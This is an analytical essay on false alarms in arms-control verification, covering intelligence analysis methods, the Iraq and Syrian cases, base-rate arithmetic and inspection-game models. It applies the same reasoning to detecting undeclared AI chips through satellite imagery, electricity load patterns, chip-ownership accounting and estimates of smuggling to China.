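If untested assumptions were the problem, a method that forces analysts to consider alternatives ought to help. The best-known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, devised by Richards Heuer of the CIA. An analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation, and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. An analyst who used the grid for the tubes would quickly have seen that secret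 buying was consistent with rockets as well as centrifuges.

An obvious weakness of the method is that it can hide how strongly evidence favours one explanation over another. If a piece of evidence would turn up 90% of the time under one explanation and 30% under another, an analyst could fairly mark it as consistent with both, and so lose a likelihood ratio of 3. The grid also doesn't by itself stop people from entering the same source on five different lines.

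Experiments with the method have been discouraging. Paul Lehner and colleagues (2008) gave 24 people a case about an explosion on an American battleship. The method reduced the tendency to favour an initial theory, but only among those who had never worked in intelligence.

David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) tested 50 intelligence analysts, some of whom had just been trained in the method. The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a person belonged to, using statistics about each tribe, so the researchers could calculate the right answer. The trained group was slightly less accurate than the untrained group. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts cut the error by 61%. In a related paper, Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel (2019) found that trained analysts skipped some of the method's steps. Karvetski,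 Mandel and Daniel Irwin (2020) compared the method with a step-by-step use of Bayes' rule and found that neither improved accuracy.

These tests were small, and the participants had clean statistics and no one trying to deceive them. A puzzle about tribes can't show whether a grid would have led an analyst in 2002 to write down "Iraq has disarmed" as a possibility. Getting analysts to list such possibilities may be the method's real value, but nobody has measured it. Averaging cancels errors only when people make different ones, so averaging the American agencies' views on Iraq would have produced a confident mistake.

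In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Alan Barnes compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what actually happened. The analysts were very good at distinguishing what would happen from what would not. They erred mostly by being underconfident, especially on harder questions and those that mattered more for policy.

That is almost the reverse of Iraq, but a more recent paper found heavy overconfidence. Jeffrey Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) examined tens of thousands of quick judgements by nearly 2,000 national security officials from NATO countries and their partners. Statements that the officials thought 90% likely were true less than 60% of the time, and they leaned towards accepting false statements as true. Answering a quiz quickly is a different task from writing a researched report that several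 colleagues read, which may account for much of the difference from the earlier findings.

Training can improve judgement a little. In a four-year forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence, Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that about an hour of training, including advice on using base rates, improved accuracy by 6 to 11%.

All of this work depends on having many questions with known answers. Accusations of secret weapons are rare, and most never get a clear answer, because few countries are invaded and searched. Suppose one agency is right 90% of the time when it claims high confidence and another only 70%. The worse agency is three times as likely to be wrong on any one such claim. Someone who initially thought they were equally likely to be dealing with either agency should be 75% sure, after one failure, that it was the worse one. Iraq is therefore some evidence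 about the quality of American analysis, but much weaker evidence than the scale of the disaster suggests. The errors about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons also don't count as three independent tests, because they came largely from one assumption.

### What the agencies changed

American reforms began before the inquiries had finished. A December 2004 law created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee all the agencies and required them to carry out alternative analysis. The WMD Commission wanted this to include groups "licensed to be troublesome" and insisted that these groups sometimes argue that a threat was smaller than people thought. The most famous earlier exercise, the "Team B" review of Soviet power in the 1970s, had argued only for a harder line.

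By 2005 the National Intelligence Council was asking the agencies that ran the sources to assess them before it issued an estimate, and it was more open in its papers about gaps in the intelligence. Since 2007, formal standards have required American analysts to separate evidence from assumptions, explain their uncertainty and consider alternatives. A 2015 revision assigned probability ranges to words such as "likely", which means 55 to 80%.

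In Britain, Butler's committee wanted the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee to be "demonstrably beyond influence", in the words of the Acronym Institute's summary. The UK Government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005) explained how ministers would carry out Butler's conclusions. The government also created a professional head of intelligence analysis to raise standards across departments.

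It is hard to know whether any of these changes prevent false alarms, for the reason just given. Laipson was sceptical of the American habit of creating a new office after each failure without closing any old ones. The fault that the inquiries documented best was that readers could not tell a guess from a fact. The standards on wording address that fault, and they faced a serious test within months.

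### The Syrian reactor

In the spring of 2007 Israel showed the United States photographs of a large building near al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert. Pictures from inside showed what looked like a nuclear reactor of the kind North Korea had built at Yongbyon to make plutonium.

The American agencies had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a nuclear weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium and no sign of work on a bomb. President George W. Bush recounts in his memoir *Decision Points* that he told Israel's prime minister he could not justify bombing a sovereign country unless his agencies said Syria had a weapons programme. Israel itself destroyed the building on 6 September 2007.

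Syria denied that the destroyed building had been a reactor, cleared the ruins and put up a new building. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited in June 2008 and found particles of processed uranium. In 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor.

The agencies identified the reactor correctly, so it is unfair to say, as people sometimes do, that they were too scarred by Iraq to recognise a bomb programme. The misunderstanding came from the word "low", which described their confidence that the reactor was part of a weapons programme. At a press briefing in April 2008, intelligence officials explained that they believed the reactor was for weapons because they could see no other purpose for it. Their confidence was low because they had little physical evidence of the rest of the programme.

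Confidence, in this sense, describes how solid the evidence is, and probability describes how likely the conclusion is. An analyst may think something is 80% likely and still have low confidence, because one new report could easily change the figure. A busy reader will tend to read "low confidence" as "probably not". The 2015 standards forbid analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, to avoid confusing the two. Because of the distinction, Bush received an accurate account in 2007 of what his agencies could prove, but a less clear one of what they believed.

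## Probability and incentives: how false alarms arise and what they do to compliance

Better analysis would prevent some false alarms, but others would remain even if every analyst reasoned perfectly. Some of these come from using an imperfect test to search for something rare, and some from a government's sensible wish to act before it is certain. Four short calculations with invented numbers show how these false alarms arise and how they affect the party under suspicion.

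### Searching for something rare

Suppose an agency screens 1,000 sites, 2 of which hide violations. Its test flags 95% of sites with violations and 5% of innocent sites.

- Real violations flagged: 2 × 95% = 1.9
- Innocent sites flagged: 998 × 5% = 49.9

The agency ends up with about 52 flagged sites, of which about 2 are real violations. The other 50 or so are false alarms, because the 5% false-alarm rate applies to the 998 sites with no violation. If 200 of the 1,000 sites had real violations, about 83% of the sites flagged by the same test would be real violations.

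The list of 52 is still useful because the agency can now look closely at 52 sites instead of 1,000. The danger is that somebody treats a site's inclusion on the list as proof. A minister who reads an alarming file about one site may never hear that the agency also screened 999 others.

A second test of the same quality would leave about four sites, nearly two of them real, if its errors were independent of the first test's. In practice the errors are often correlated. An ordinary ammunition depot needs a water tanker and bare ground for fire safety, so a test that looks for tankers and another that looks for levelled ground will tend to wrongly flag the same depots.

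In 1979 Harold Brown, the American defence secretary, described an official scale on which "high confidence" verification meant a 90 to 100% chance of detecting a violation. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, objected that such a scale leaves out false alarms, so a government could get a perfect score by accusing everybody.

O'Neill also showed that a better verification system can leave a government less sure whether an alarm is right. Suppose that under an old system 200 of 1,000 parties cheat. The system flags 60% of the cheats and 5% of the innocent, or 120 cheats and 40 innocents, so an alarm is right 75% of the time. A new system flags 90% of cheats and only 4% of innocents. Knowing this, all but 50 of the cheats stop. The new system flags 45 cheats and 38 innocents, so an alarm is now right only 54% of the time. The new system is still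 better, because there is less cheating, fewer cheats escape and slightly fewer innocents come under suspicion.

American officials in the 1980s often demanded verification that would leave little ambiguity. O'Neill thought this was the wrong goal, because some of the ambiguity comes from successful deterrence.

### Counting one source twice

A 10% suspicion rises to 64% after two independent reports that each multiply the odds by four, but only to 31% if both reports come from the same source, because the second then adds no new evidence.

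Analysts often don't know whether a second report is independent or copies the first. Suppose an independent report has an 80% chance of appearing if the site is guilty and a 20% chance if it is innocent, and the second report is equally likely to be independent or a copy. A copy always agrees, so the chance of a matching second report is 90% if the site is guilty and 60% if it is innocent. The second report therefore multiplies the odds of guilt by only 1.5, which raises the probability from 31% to 40%. The probability would stay at 31% if the report were known to be a copy and rise to 64% if it were known to be independent. The result is below the midpoint of those two figures because agreement makes copying more likely.

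Requiring two sources before making an accusation does little to prevent false alarms unless someone traces both reports to their origin. Nobody had done this for the two matching conclusions about al-Shifa.

### How sure to be before acting

A government rarely has the option of waiting until it is certain. Let C1 be the cost of acting against an innocent party and C2 the cost of sparing a guilty one. If the probability of guilt is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, and holding back has an expected cost of p × C2. Acting is better when

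p > C1 ÷ (C1 + C2)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is nine times worse than a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. Even if it follows the rule correctly, a government that acts on cases right at the 10% threshold will hit an innocent party nine times out of ten.

People accept this kind of reasoning about fire alarms. Most evacuations are unnecessary, but standing in a car park for ten minutes does little harm. Sandy Berger reasoned the same way when he feared nerve gas in the New York subway, and that reasoning could justify acting on quite a weak suspicion. But the rule is reliable only if the estimates of harm are, and anyone who already wants to act can usually imagine a missed threat terrible enough to justify it.

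O'Neill's more general version of the rule makes C1 and C2 easier to check. It gives separate values to accusing a guilty party, accusing an innocent one, leaving a guilty party alone and leaving an innocent one alone. C2 is then the difference in value between leaving a guilty party alone and acting against it, so it depends on how much good the action does. If bin Laden's chemists could have carried on at another site in Khartoum, destroying al-Shifa would have prevented little even if the plant was guilty. C2 would then have been smaller than the horror of a gas attack suggests, and the threshold higher. C1 should have included the lost medicine as well as the watchman's life.

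A government that strikes a factory on a 10% suspicion that it was making an ingredient of nerve gas can honestly say that the risk was too great to ignore, but it can't honestly present the suspicion as fact.

A government usually has options besides striking and doing nothing, such as inspecting first. Suppose C1 is 1, C2 is 9 and the probability of guilt is 20%. Striking has an expected loss of 0.8, and doing nothing has one of 1.8. Now suppose the government inspects first, with a 90% chance of finding a real weapon, and the delay adds a loss of 0.1. If it strikes only when inspectors find something, there is a 2% chance that a weapon exists and goes undetected, which adds an expected loss of 0.18. The total is 0.28, about a third of the expected loss from striking at once. Inspection loses this advantage if the delay is very harmful or if inspectors would probably miss the weapon.

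### Why false accusations encourage cheating

A party to an agreement chooses whether to comply, and its choice depends partly on what happens to parties that comply. The discussion so far has left out that choice.

Let d be the chance that a guilty party is accused, f the chance that an innocent one is, P the penalty that follows an accusation and G the gain from cheating. An honest party expects to lose f × P, while a cheat expects to gain G and lose d × P. A party that cares only about these costs and benefits will comply only if

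(d − f) × P ≥ G

With d = 0.8, P = 10 and f = 0.1, the agreement deters anyone whose gain from cheating is 7 or less. If f rises to 0.4, the limit falls to 4, even though cheats are just as likely to be caught. A party that could gain 5 would now cheat. If f reached 0.8, compliant parties would be accused as often as cheats, so no penalty, however harsh, would deter anyone.

The accuser could try to restore the old limit by raising the penalty to 17.5. But an honest party would then expect to lose 7, compared with 1 originally, and might reasonably prefer to leave the agreement.

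In practice, d and f both rise when an accuser demands less proof. The table compares three standards of proof, with the penalty for a guilty party fixed at 10. In the last column, the innocent can clear their names but lose 2 by doing so.

| Standard of proof | Chance of accusation if guilty | Chance of accusation if innocent | Largest gain deterred, innocent pay 10 | Largest gain deterred, innocent pay 2 |
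|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 2% | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Moderate | 80% | 10% | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Loose | 95% | 40% | 5.5 | 8.7 |

When false accusations bring the full penalty, the moderate standard of evidence deters the most cheating, because the strict one lets too many cheats escape and the loose one punishes too many honest parties. If the innocent can easily clear their names, the loose standard works best. An agreement can therefore use a very sensitive alarm if it has a quick and trusted way to identify false ones.

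### Inspection games

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector and a party that may want to break the rules. Game theorists have studied these games since the early 1960s, when the US government's arms control agency commissioned some of the first serious work. *Inspection games*, by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, surveys the field, which now extends to auditing, insurance and pollution.

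The simplest example is a ticket inspector on a bus. If a ticket costs €3 and the fine is €60, checking one passenger in 20 makes dodging the fare cost the same on average as paying it. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) applies this model to Munich's public transport and then extends it to arms control, where inspectors can also raise false alarms.

In the arms control version, a state gains if it cheats undetected and suffers a sanction if inspectors catch it. False alarms hurt both sides, though Avenhaus assumes that they hurt the state less than a real sanction would and the inspectors less than real cheating would. The state prefers to comply if its expected loss from false alarms is smaller than its expected loss from cheating. This condition is very close to the one above.

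But if the inspector can choose each time whether to inspect, full compliance cannot last. When every state complies, inspections produce only false alarms, so the inspector would rather not inspect, and then states would start to cheat. In the model's equilibrium, states cheat just often enough to make inspections worthwhile. Suppose catching a cheat is worth ten times as much to the inspector as avoiding a false alarm, and inspections catch 80% of cheats. Under Avenhaus's formula, raising the false-alarm rate from 10% to 40% then increases the frequency of cheating from about 1% to about 5%.

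The result changes if the inspector commits in advance to inspecting every time and credibly announces the false-alarm rate it will tolerate. States then comply, and the inspector does best by choosing the lowest rate that still deters violations. That rate is above zero because, in the model, a test with no false alarms also detects no violations.

In *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2011) asked whether false alarms matter for surprise visits to nuclear plants, using a model with two visits a year and a final stocktaking that always reveals any cheating. Suppose each visit has an even chance of detecting cheating, and the expected loss from false alarms per visit is a tenth of what the operator would gain from a full year of cheating. Their formula implies that the penalty for cheating must then be a quarter higher than it would be without false alarms. They expected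 the real loss from false alarms to be much smaller and concluded that planners could ignore it.

That conclusion is reasonable for a plant where a false alarm means a few days of recounting. *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time* (Rothenstein and Zamir, 2002) makes a similar assumption in a model of pollution, where a further investigation reveals whether an alarm was justified. But a false alarm does further harm in this model. The inspector has only one visit before the final check, so after an alarm the factory's manager knows the visit is over and the factory can start polluting. If the visit never misses pollution that has already begun, a false-alarm rate of 40% lengthens the expected period of undetected pollution from about 37% to 41% of the total time.

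Iraq fits these models badly because it had no easy way to prove it wasn't hiding weapons. It had destroyed the records that might have helped, and there was no final accounting that everyone had agreed to accept. The false alarm of 2003 led to invasion, as a correct alarm would have.

Iraq also did not rebuild its stockpiles, although the compliance condition suggests that it should have. Sanctions continued after it had destroyed its weapons, so it seemed to gain little by complying. One likely reason it did not rearm is that sanctions and inspections made rearmament difficult, which reduced the gain from cheating. Another is that Saddam still hoped the sanctions would be lifted and, according to the Iraq Survey Group, meant to return to chemical weapons afterwards.

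### War on suspicion

In inspection games, someone other than the accuser usually sets the penalty. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) consider a case where the only penalty the accuser can impose is a preventive war, an attack on a rival before it becomes stronger.

In the model, a state can invest in weapons that take time to change the balance of power. If its rival can see the investment, the threat of attack deters the state from investing, and peace prevails. If the investment is secret, the state may hope to have the weapons before its rival can respond. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

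A simplified version with invented numbers shows how often such wars would be mistakes. Suppose the rival would lose 2 by going to war and 20 if it let the weapons appear. It should attack if the probability of secret arming is above 2 ÷ 20, or 10%. If states armed less often than that, the rival would leave them alone, and more of them would be tempted to arm. If they armed more often, the rival would always attack and arming would be pointless. The share of states that arm therefore settles at 10%, and nine in ten of the wars are against a state that was not arming.

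If the cost of war falls to 1, the frequency of arming falls to 5%, and 19 in 20 wars are mistakes. The political scientist David Lake, replying to Debs and Monteiro on the blog Duck of Minerva, also identified war's low cost, its effectiveness and uncertainty about the rival's programme as the conditions that matter in their model. A powerful state that expects an easy victory has less reason to check whether its suspicions are correct.

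Much of this model fits Iraq, which had hidden a nuclear programme before 1991 and which American leaders expected to defeat quickly. But the accuser in the model knows how uncertain it is, whereas American intelligence agencies claimed high confidence and senior officials sounded even more certain. The accuser in the simplified version also receives no new information, while inspectors in Iraq were reporting every few weeks. Finally, the war cost more than American leaders expected, so even if they had applied the rule correctly, their estimate would have given them the wrong threshold.

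### Doubt as a substitute for weapons

A state without weapons may prefer that its enemies remain unsure whether it has any. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, call this "deterrence by doubt" and argue that it can sometimes make everyone safer.

In their model, a small power decides whether to develop advanced weapons and whether to admit inspectors. A big power then decides whether to attack. It may be a hawk that always attacks, a dove that never does, or an opportunist that attacks only if it thinks the small power is weak.

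Suppose that a small power would lose 10 if it were attacked. If inspectors reveal that it is unarmed, it faces a 50% chance of attack, an expected loss of 5. Developing weapons would cost 2 but reduce the chance of attack to 20%, bringing the total expected loss to 4, so it arms. Now suppose it refuses inspections and faces a 30% chance of attack whether or not it is armed. It expects to lose 3 if it stays unarmed and 5 if it arms, so it has no reason to arm. But the big power's doubt must have some basis, because if it knew that states in this position never armed, it would no longer be deterred.

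In the model, the big power can send a tough message demanding inspections or a conciliatory one, and the tough message always makes its opponent more likely to arm. Opportunists send the tough message because they want to know whether an attack would be safe. Hawks and doves have already made up their minds, so both prefer the conciliatory message, which reduces the risk of facing an armed opponent.

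Baliga and Sjöström assume that inspectors never make mistakes, so errors arise only when the big power has to guess. One such error is attacking a state that turns out to be armed. They also allow for a "crazy" small power that might share its weapons with terrorists. If the big power becomes convinced that it faces one, evidence of weapons encourages an attack instead of deterring it.

They use Saddam as an example. According to research they quote, he rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt about his weapons because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. This is a doubtful description of Iraq in 2002, since Iraq readmitted inspectors that year and its records offer little support for a deliberate bluff. Iraq better fits the "crazy" small power, since American leaders argued that it might give its weapons to terrorists. If those leaders believed this, any doubt about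 Iraq's weapons made it more of a target.

### Why an innocent state may refuse inspectors

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) offer a simpler reason to keep inspectors out. An inspector who checks a base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it.

Monitoring must therefore be intrusive enough to deter cheating, but must not reveal so much that the other side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the two sides will not reach an agreement, even though both would be better off with one.

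Britain faced this problem between the world wars. In 1932 the Admiralty opposed inspections partly because some of its stocks had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was safe only while other countries didn't know. An outsider could easily have mistaken this opposition for a sign of secret strength. Battleships were easier to limit because they took several years to build and spies could see the construction, so no inspectors were needed.

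Coe and Vaynman leave false positives out of their model. They note that a modest number would not change the main result, but more would make agreements harder to sustain, because a state that complied might still be punished. The compliance condition shows how this could happen. Suppose the penalty is 10, the gain from cheating is 6, and the monitored state cannot safely accept inspections that would catch more than 75% of cheats. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, inspections need to catch 70% to deter cheating, so an agreement is possible. With a rate of 20%, they need to catch 80%, which is more than the state can accept, so no agreement is possible.

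The argument fits Iraq in the 1990s well, because the people who had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam. The CIA reportedly used inspectors' visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. A frightened ruler with no weapons would also have resisted, but senior American officials mostly took Iraq's resistance as a sign that it was hiding weapons.

The conflict between transparency and security explains the last months before the war less well, because Iraq was then letting inspectors in and the United States still invaded. Coe and Vaynman argue that without this conflict, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. Their argument assumes the United States would have accepted the result, which is doubtful given how it treated the inspectors' findings in March 2003.

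Coe and Vaynman also disagree with Debs and Monteiro about whether inspectors could ever have proved that Iraq had no weapons programme. They say that enough inspectors could have watched every possible site, and cite the Iraq Survey Group as proof that such a search was affordable. But the group worked after the invasion, when Saddam's government was gone and many of its officials were in custody, so its work doesn't show how much inspection Saddam could have allowed without endangering his regime.

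In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval inside a country can sometimes make agreements easier to reach. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings may want a lightly monitored agreement as insurance, while those that had expected deception may risk one with intensive inspections.

Negotiators can also make inspections less revealing. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union be allowed to inspect almost any missile site at any time, but then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. For the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, American officials devised a sensor for the exit of a Soviet missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles.

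## Signs of hidden AI chips and how they can mislead

No chip-limit agreement is in force, so there is no record of how often accusations of hidden compute turn out to be true. The evidence on error rates comes from a few small tests and simulations, and from estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China. Much of the evidence an accuser would use is of the same kinds used against Iraq, including satellite images, purchases, gaps in the accounts and informants.

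### Buildings seen from above

AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a large data centre needs cooling equipment that is usually visible from above. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group finds and measures AI data centres, lists three signs that together distinguish these sites from warehouses and factories: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation.

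The signs are harder to detect in smaller buildings. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) put the lower limit for reliable detection by satellite at about 10 megawatts (MW), roughly the power that 10,000 H100-equivalents need. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Usual cooling | Where else it appears |
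|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough to deserve a closer look, though a chiller on the roof of a mid-size building is not.

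The 10 MW limit comes from one small test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer tested a classifier meant to recognise data centres. It found every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below it, which had capacities of 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four misses are weak evidence, since a classifier that could find half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

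No false-positive rate is given for the classifier, so it is unclear how often it mistakes other buildings for data centres. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings (Parshall, 2026, *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*). A program that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would produce about 5,900 false alarms.

Pictures can also mislead about the size of a known data centre. Epoch AI estimates a site's power from the type of cooling equipment and the number and size of its fans. For a Google building in Omaha, the estimate almost exactly matched a permit. But at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

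Epoch AI thinks that about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Suppose 50 operators each correctly declare the power use of one site. About 10 of the estimates will be off by more than that factor. If overestimates and underestimates are equally common, about five sites will appear to use at least 40% more power than declared, which an accuser could easily mistake for evidence of undeclared chips.

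### Electricity use

Most businesses use much less electricity at night, while AI chips often run around the clock. Engineers measure how steady electricity use is with the load factor, average power divided by peak power. It is about 0.5 for a typical business and close to 1 for a machine that runs constantly.

Parshall asked whether electricity records could reveal clusters as small as 16 H100-equivalents, the size from which a draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would require registration. With cooling, such a cluster draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. About 943,000 American commercial buildings use more than 25 kilowatts on average, so power use alone does little to identify a cluster.

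A steady load is much rarer. Among 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, only 6 (0.8%) had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. In a computer model of the national building stock, about 7 or 8 of 492,000 buildings did. Parshall treats both results as good news for inspectors, but they imply very different numbers of false alarms. At the measured rate, the screen would flag about 3,700 of the 492,000 buildings. The measured buildings were a convenience sample, which may exaggerate the problem, but a model of typical buildings may leave out the unusual ones that a screen would flag.

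Many sites without hidden AI chips also use power steadily. Koopmanschap and Barten list cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration, telephone exchanges, large hospitals, smelters, paper mills and chemical plants. US government statisticians have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of about 75 MW each, which is far above the satellite limit.

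Ordinary data centres can also be mistaken for hidden AI sites. An estimate from 2023 put the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, which was probably too low. An analyst can correctly identify a secretive building as a data centre but wrongly conclude that it contains AI chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining satellite pictures with power records, because the two are independent. The results are less independent than the instruments, since the same harmless building can look suspicious in both. A big cold store, for example, has conspicuous cooling equipment and draws power steadily, so both checks would tend to flag it. Iraq's ammunition depots produced false positives in a similar way.

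Electricity companies already look for suspicious customers. Sacramento's municipal utility helped police search for cannabis growers by giving them lists of customers whose power use averaged more than 3.8 kW, and a civil liberties group sued. A large household with electric heating and an electric car might use that much in winter.

A power meter at a declared data centre can be used to check whether the operator is training a model when it has declared only inference (running finished models for users). During training, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, usually about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Power use during inference is more irregular. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In five-minute recordings, it caught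 at least 96% of training runs by operators who were not trying to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

A day has 288 five-minute periods, so at that rate an innocent data centre would set off about three alarms a day. To reduce these false alarms, Kimpson and colleagues combine the recordings and raise an alarm only when the accumulated evidence is strong. This method gave three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

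But all of the recordings were simulated, and the false-alarm rate is reliable only if real inference resembles the simulation. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their detector finds a rhythm, which may have causes other than training. A scientific program can produce a similar rhythm, and so can a large batch of test questions sent to a finished model. When they measured a single real chip, its power controller produced a cycle every two or three seconds. The detector would also pick up small training runs, which an agreement might permit.

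A few such cases would make an alarm much less informative. At the simulated error rates, an alarm from one recording has a likelihood ratio of 96. If one innocent data centre in ten did work that always set off the detector, the ratio would fall to about 9. Physicists searching for gravitational waves have a similar problem, and they keep a list of rhythms their own instruments are known to produce. Inspectors could do the same for each data centre if the operator let them study its hardware first.

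### Chips without a named owner

Because buildings are hard to judge from outside, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends concentrating on the chips. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so an agreement could track new ones from the factory, but chips already sold are harder to account for.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and about 3.4 million to a category called "Other". Someone alleging a secret stockpile could make these figures sound alarming.

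Epoch AI calculates "Other" by estimating total sales and subtracting the chips of the big owners it has studied, according to its *Methodology* for the ownership count. Its *FAQ* says the most important owners in the category are probably "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI computing. A neocloud may advertise its data centres on its own website and still be counted in "Other" because Epoch AI has not yet added it to the list of owners.

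The total is also an estimate, based mainly on chip makers' revenue and average prices. If it were 5% too high, it would include a million chips that don't exist. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records an error of that size. Until 15 April 2026, the group had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other", which inflated that category by about 1 million H100-equivalents.

The correction also suggests that the 20.2 million figure is in H100-equivalents, not physical chips. The changelog gives 1 million H100-equivalents as about 5% of the total, which implies a total of about 20 million. By Parshall's figures, one Nvidia B200 counts as about 2.25 H100s, so a hall with 1,000 H100-equivalents of B200s contains only about 440 chips. An inspector who mistook the 1,000 for a chip count would conclude that more than half the chips were missing.

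Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They reasonably use this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. Like the gap in Iraq's chemical accounts, this figure isn't an estimate of what anyone is hiding. A cluster would be that large only if one party owned every missing chip and kept them all together.

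Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres covered 15% of the world's AI chips. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of global AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79%. Most of the increase presumably came from researchers cataloguing more buildings. A chip's absence from the catalogue therefore does not mean that someone is hiding it.

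### Estimates of smuggling to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smugglers have certainly got some through, but the total is much less certain. One plea deal covers 1,776 H100s that are believed to have reached China.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
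| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The medians cover different periods and use different units, so they look further apart than they are. For 2024 alone, Epoch AI estimates about 169,000 chips, which is close to the figure from Grunewald and Fist, who wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

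Grunewald and Fist built a statistical model that extrapolates from cases in the press. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. They call these data patchy and probably unreliable, and dealers can indeed advertise chips they have yet to obtain or that other dealers are also advertising. But they write that the evidence "strongly suggests" that smugglers moved at least 100,000 chips in 2024, a much more confident claim than a range starting at 10,000.

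Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. First, it listed public allegations of chips leaving legal supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. Second, it multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the likely sales of each, which gave about 700,000. It averaged the two simulations to get its final estimate.

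The allegations cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly 90% of them. In the larger case, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In the indictment, they allege that most of the servers went to China but explicitly trace only $510 million worth there.

In the other case, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips, roughly 50,000, may have gone to China. They may also have been in a warehouse, in transit or with another lawful buyer when Nvidia counted. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

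The adjustment for undetected smuggling makes an even bigger difference. Epoch AI's central guess is that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, partly because that is roughly the rate for tax evasion. It considers anything from 10 to 80% plausible, and the estimated total is eight times as large at 10% as at 80%. An estimate like this is useful for deciding whether to spend more on customs officers, but it would be poor evidence for accusing a particular company or government of having a particular number of chips.

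The three estimates are also not independent, so their similarity is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. ChinaTalk started from Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used part of their method to estimate dealers' sales. All three rely heavily on the same few newspaper investigations. Epoch AI's two approaches also share some cases, so averaging them probably makes the final range too narrow.

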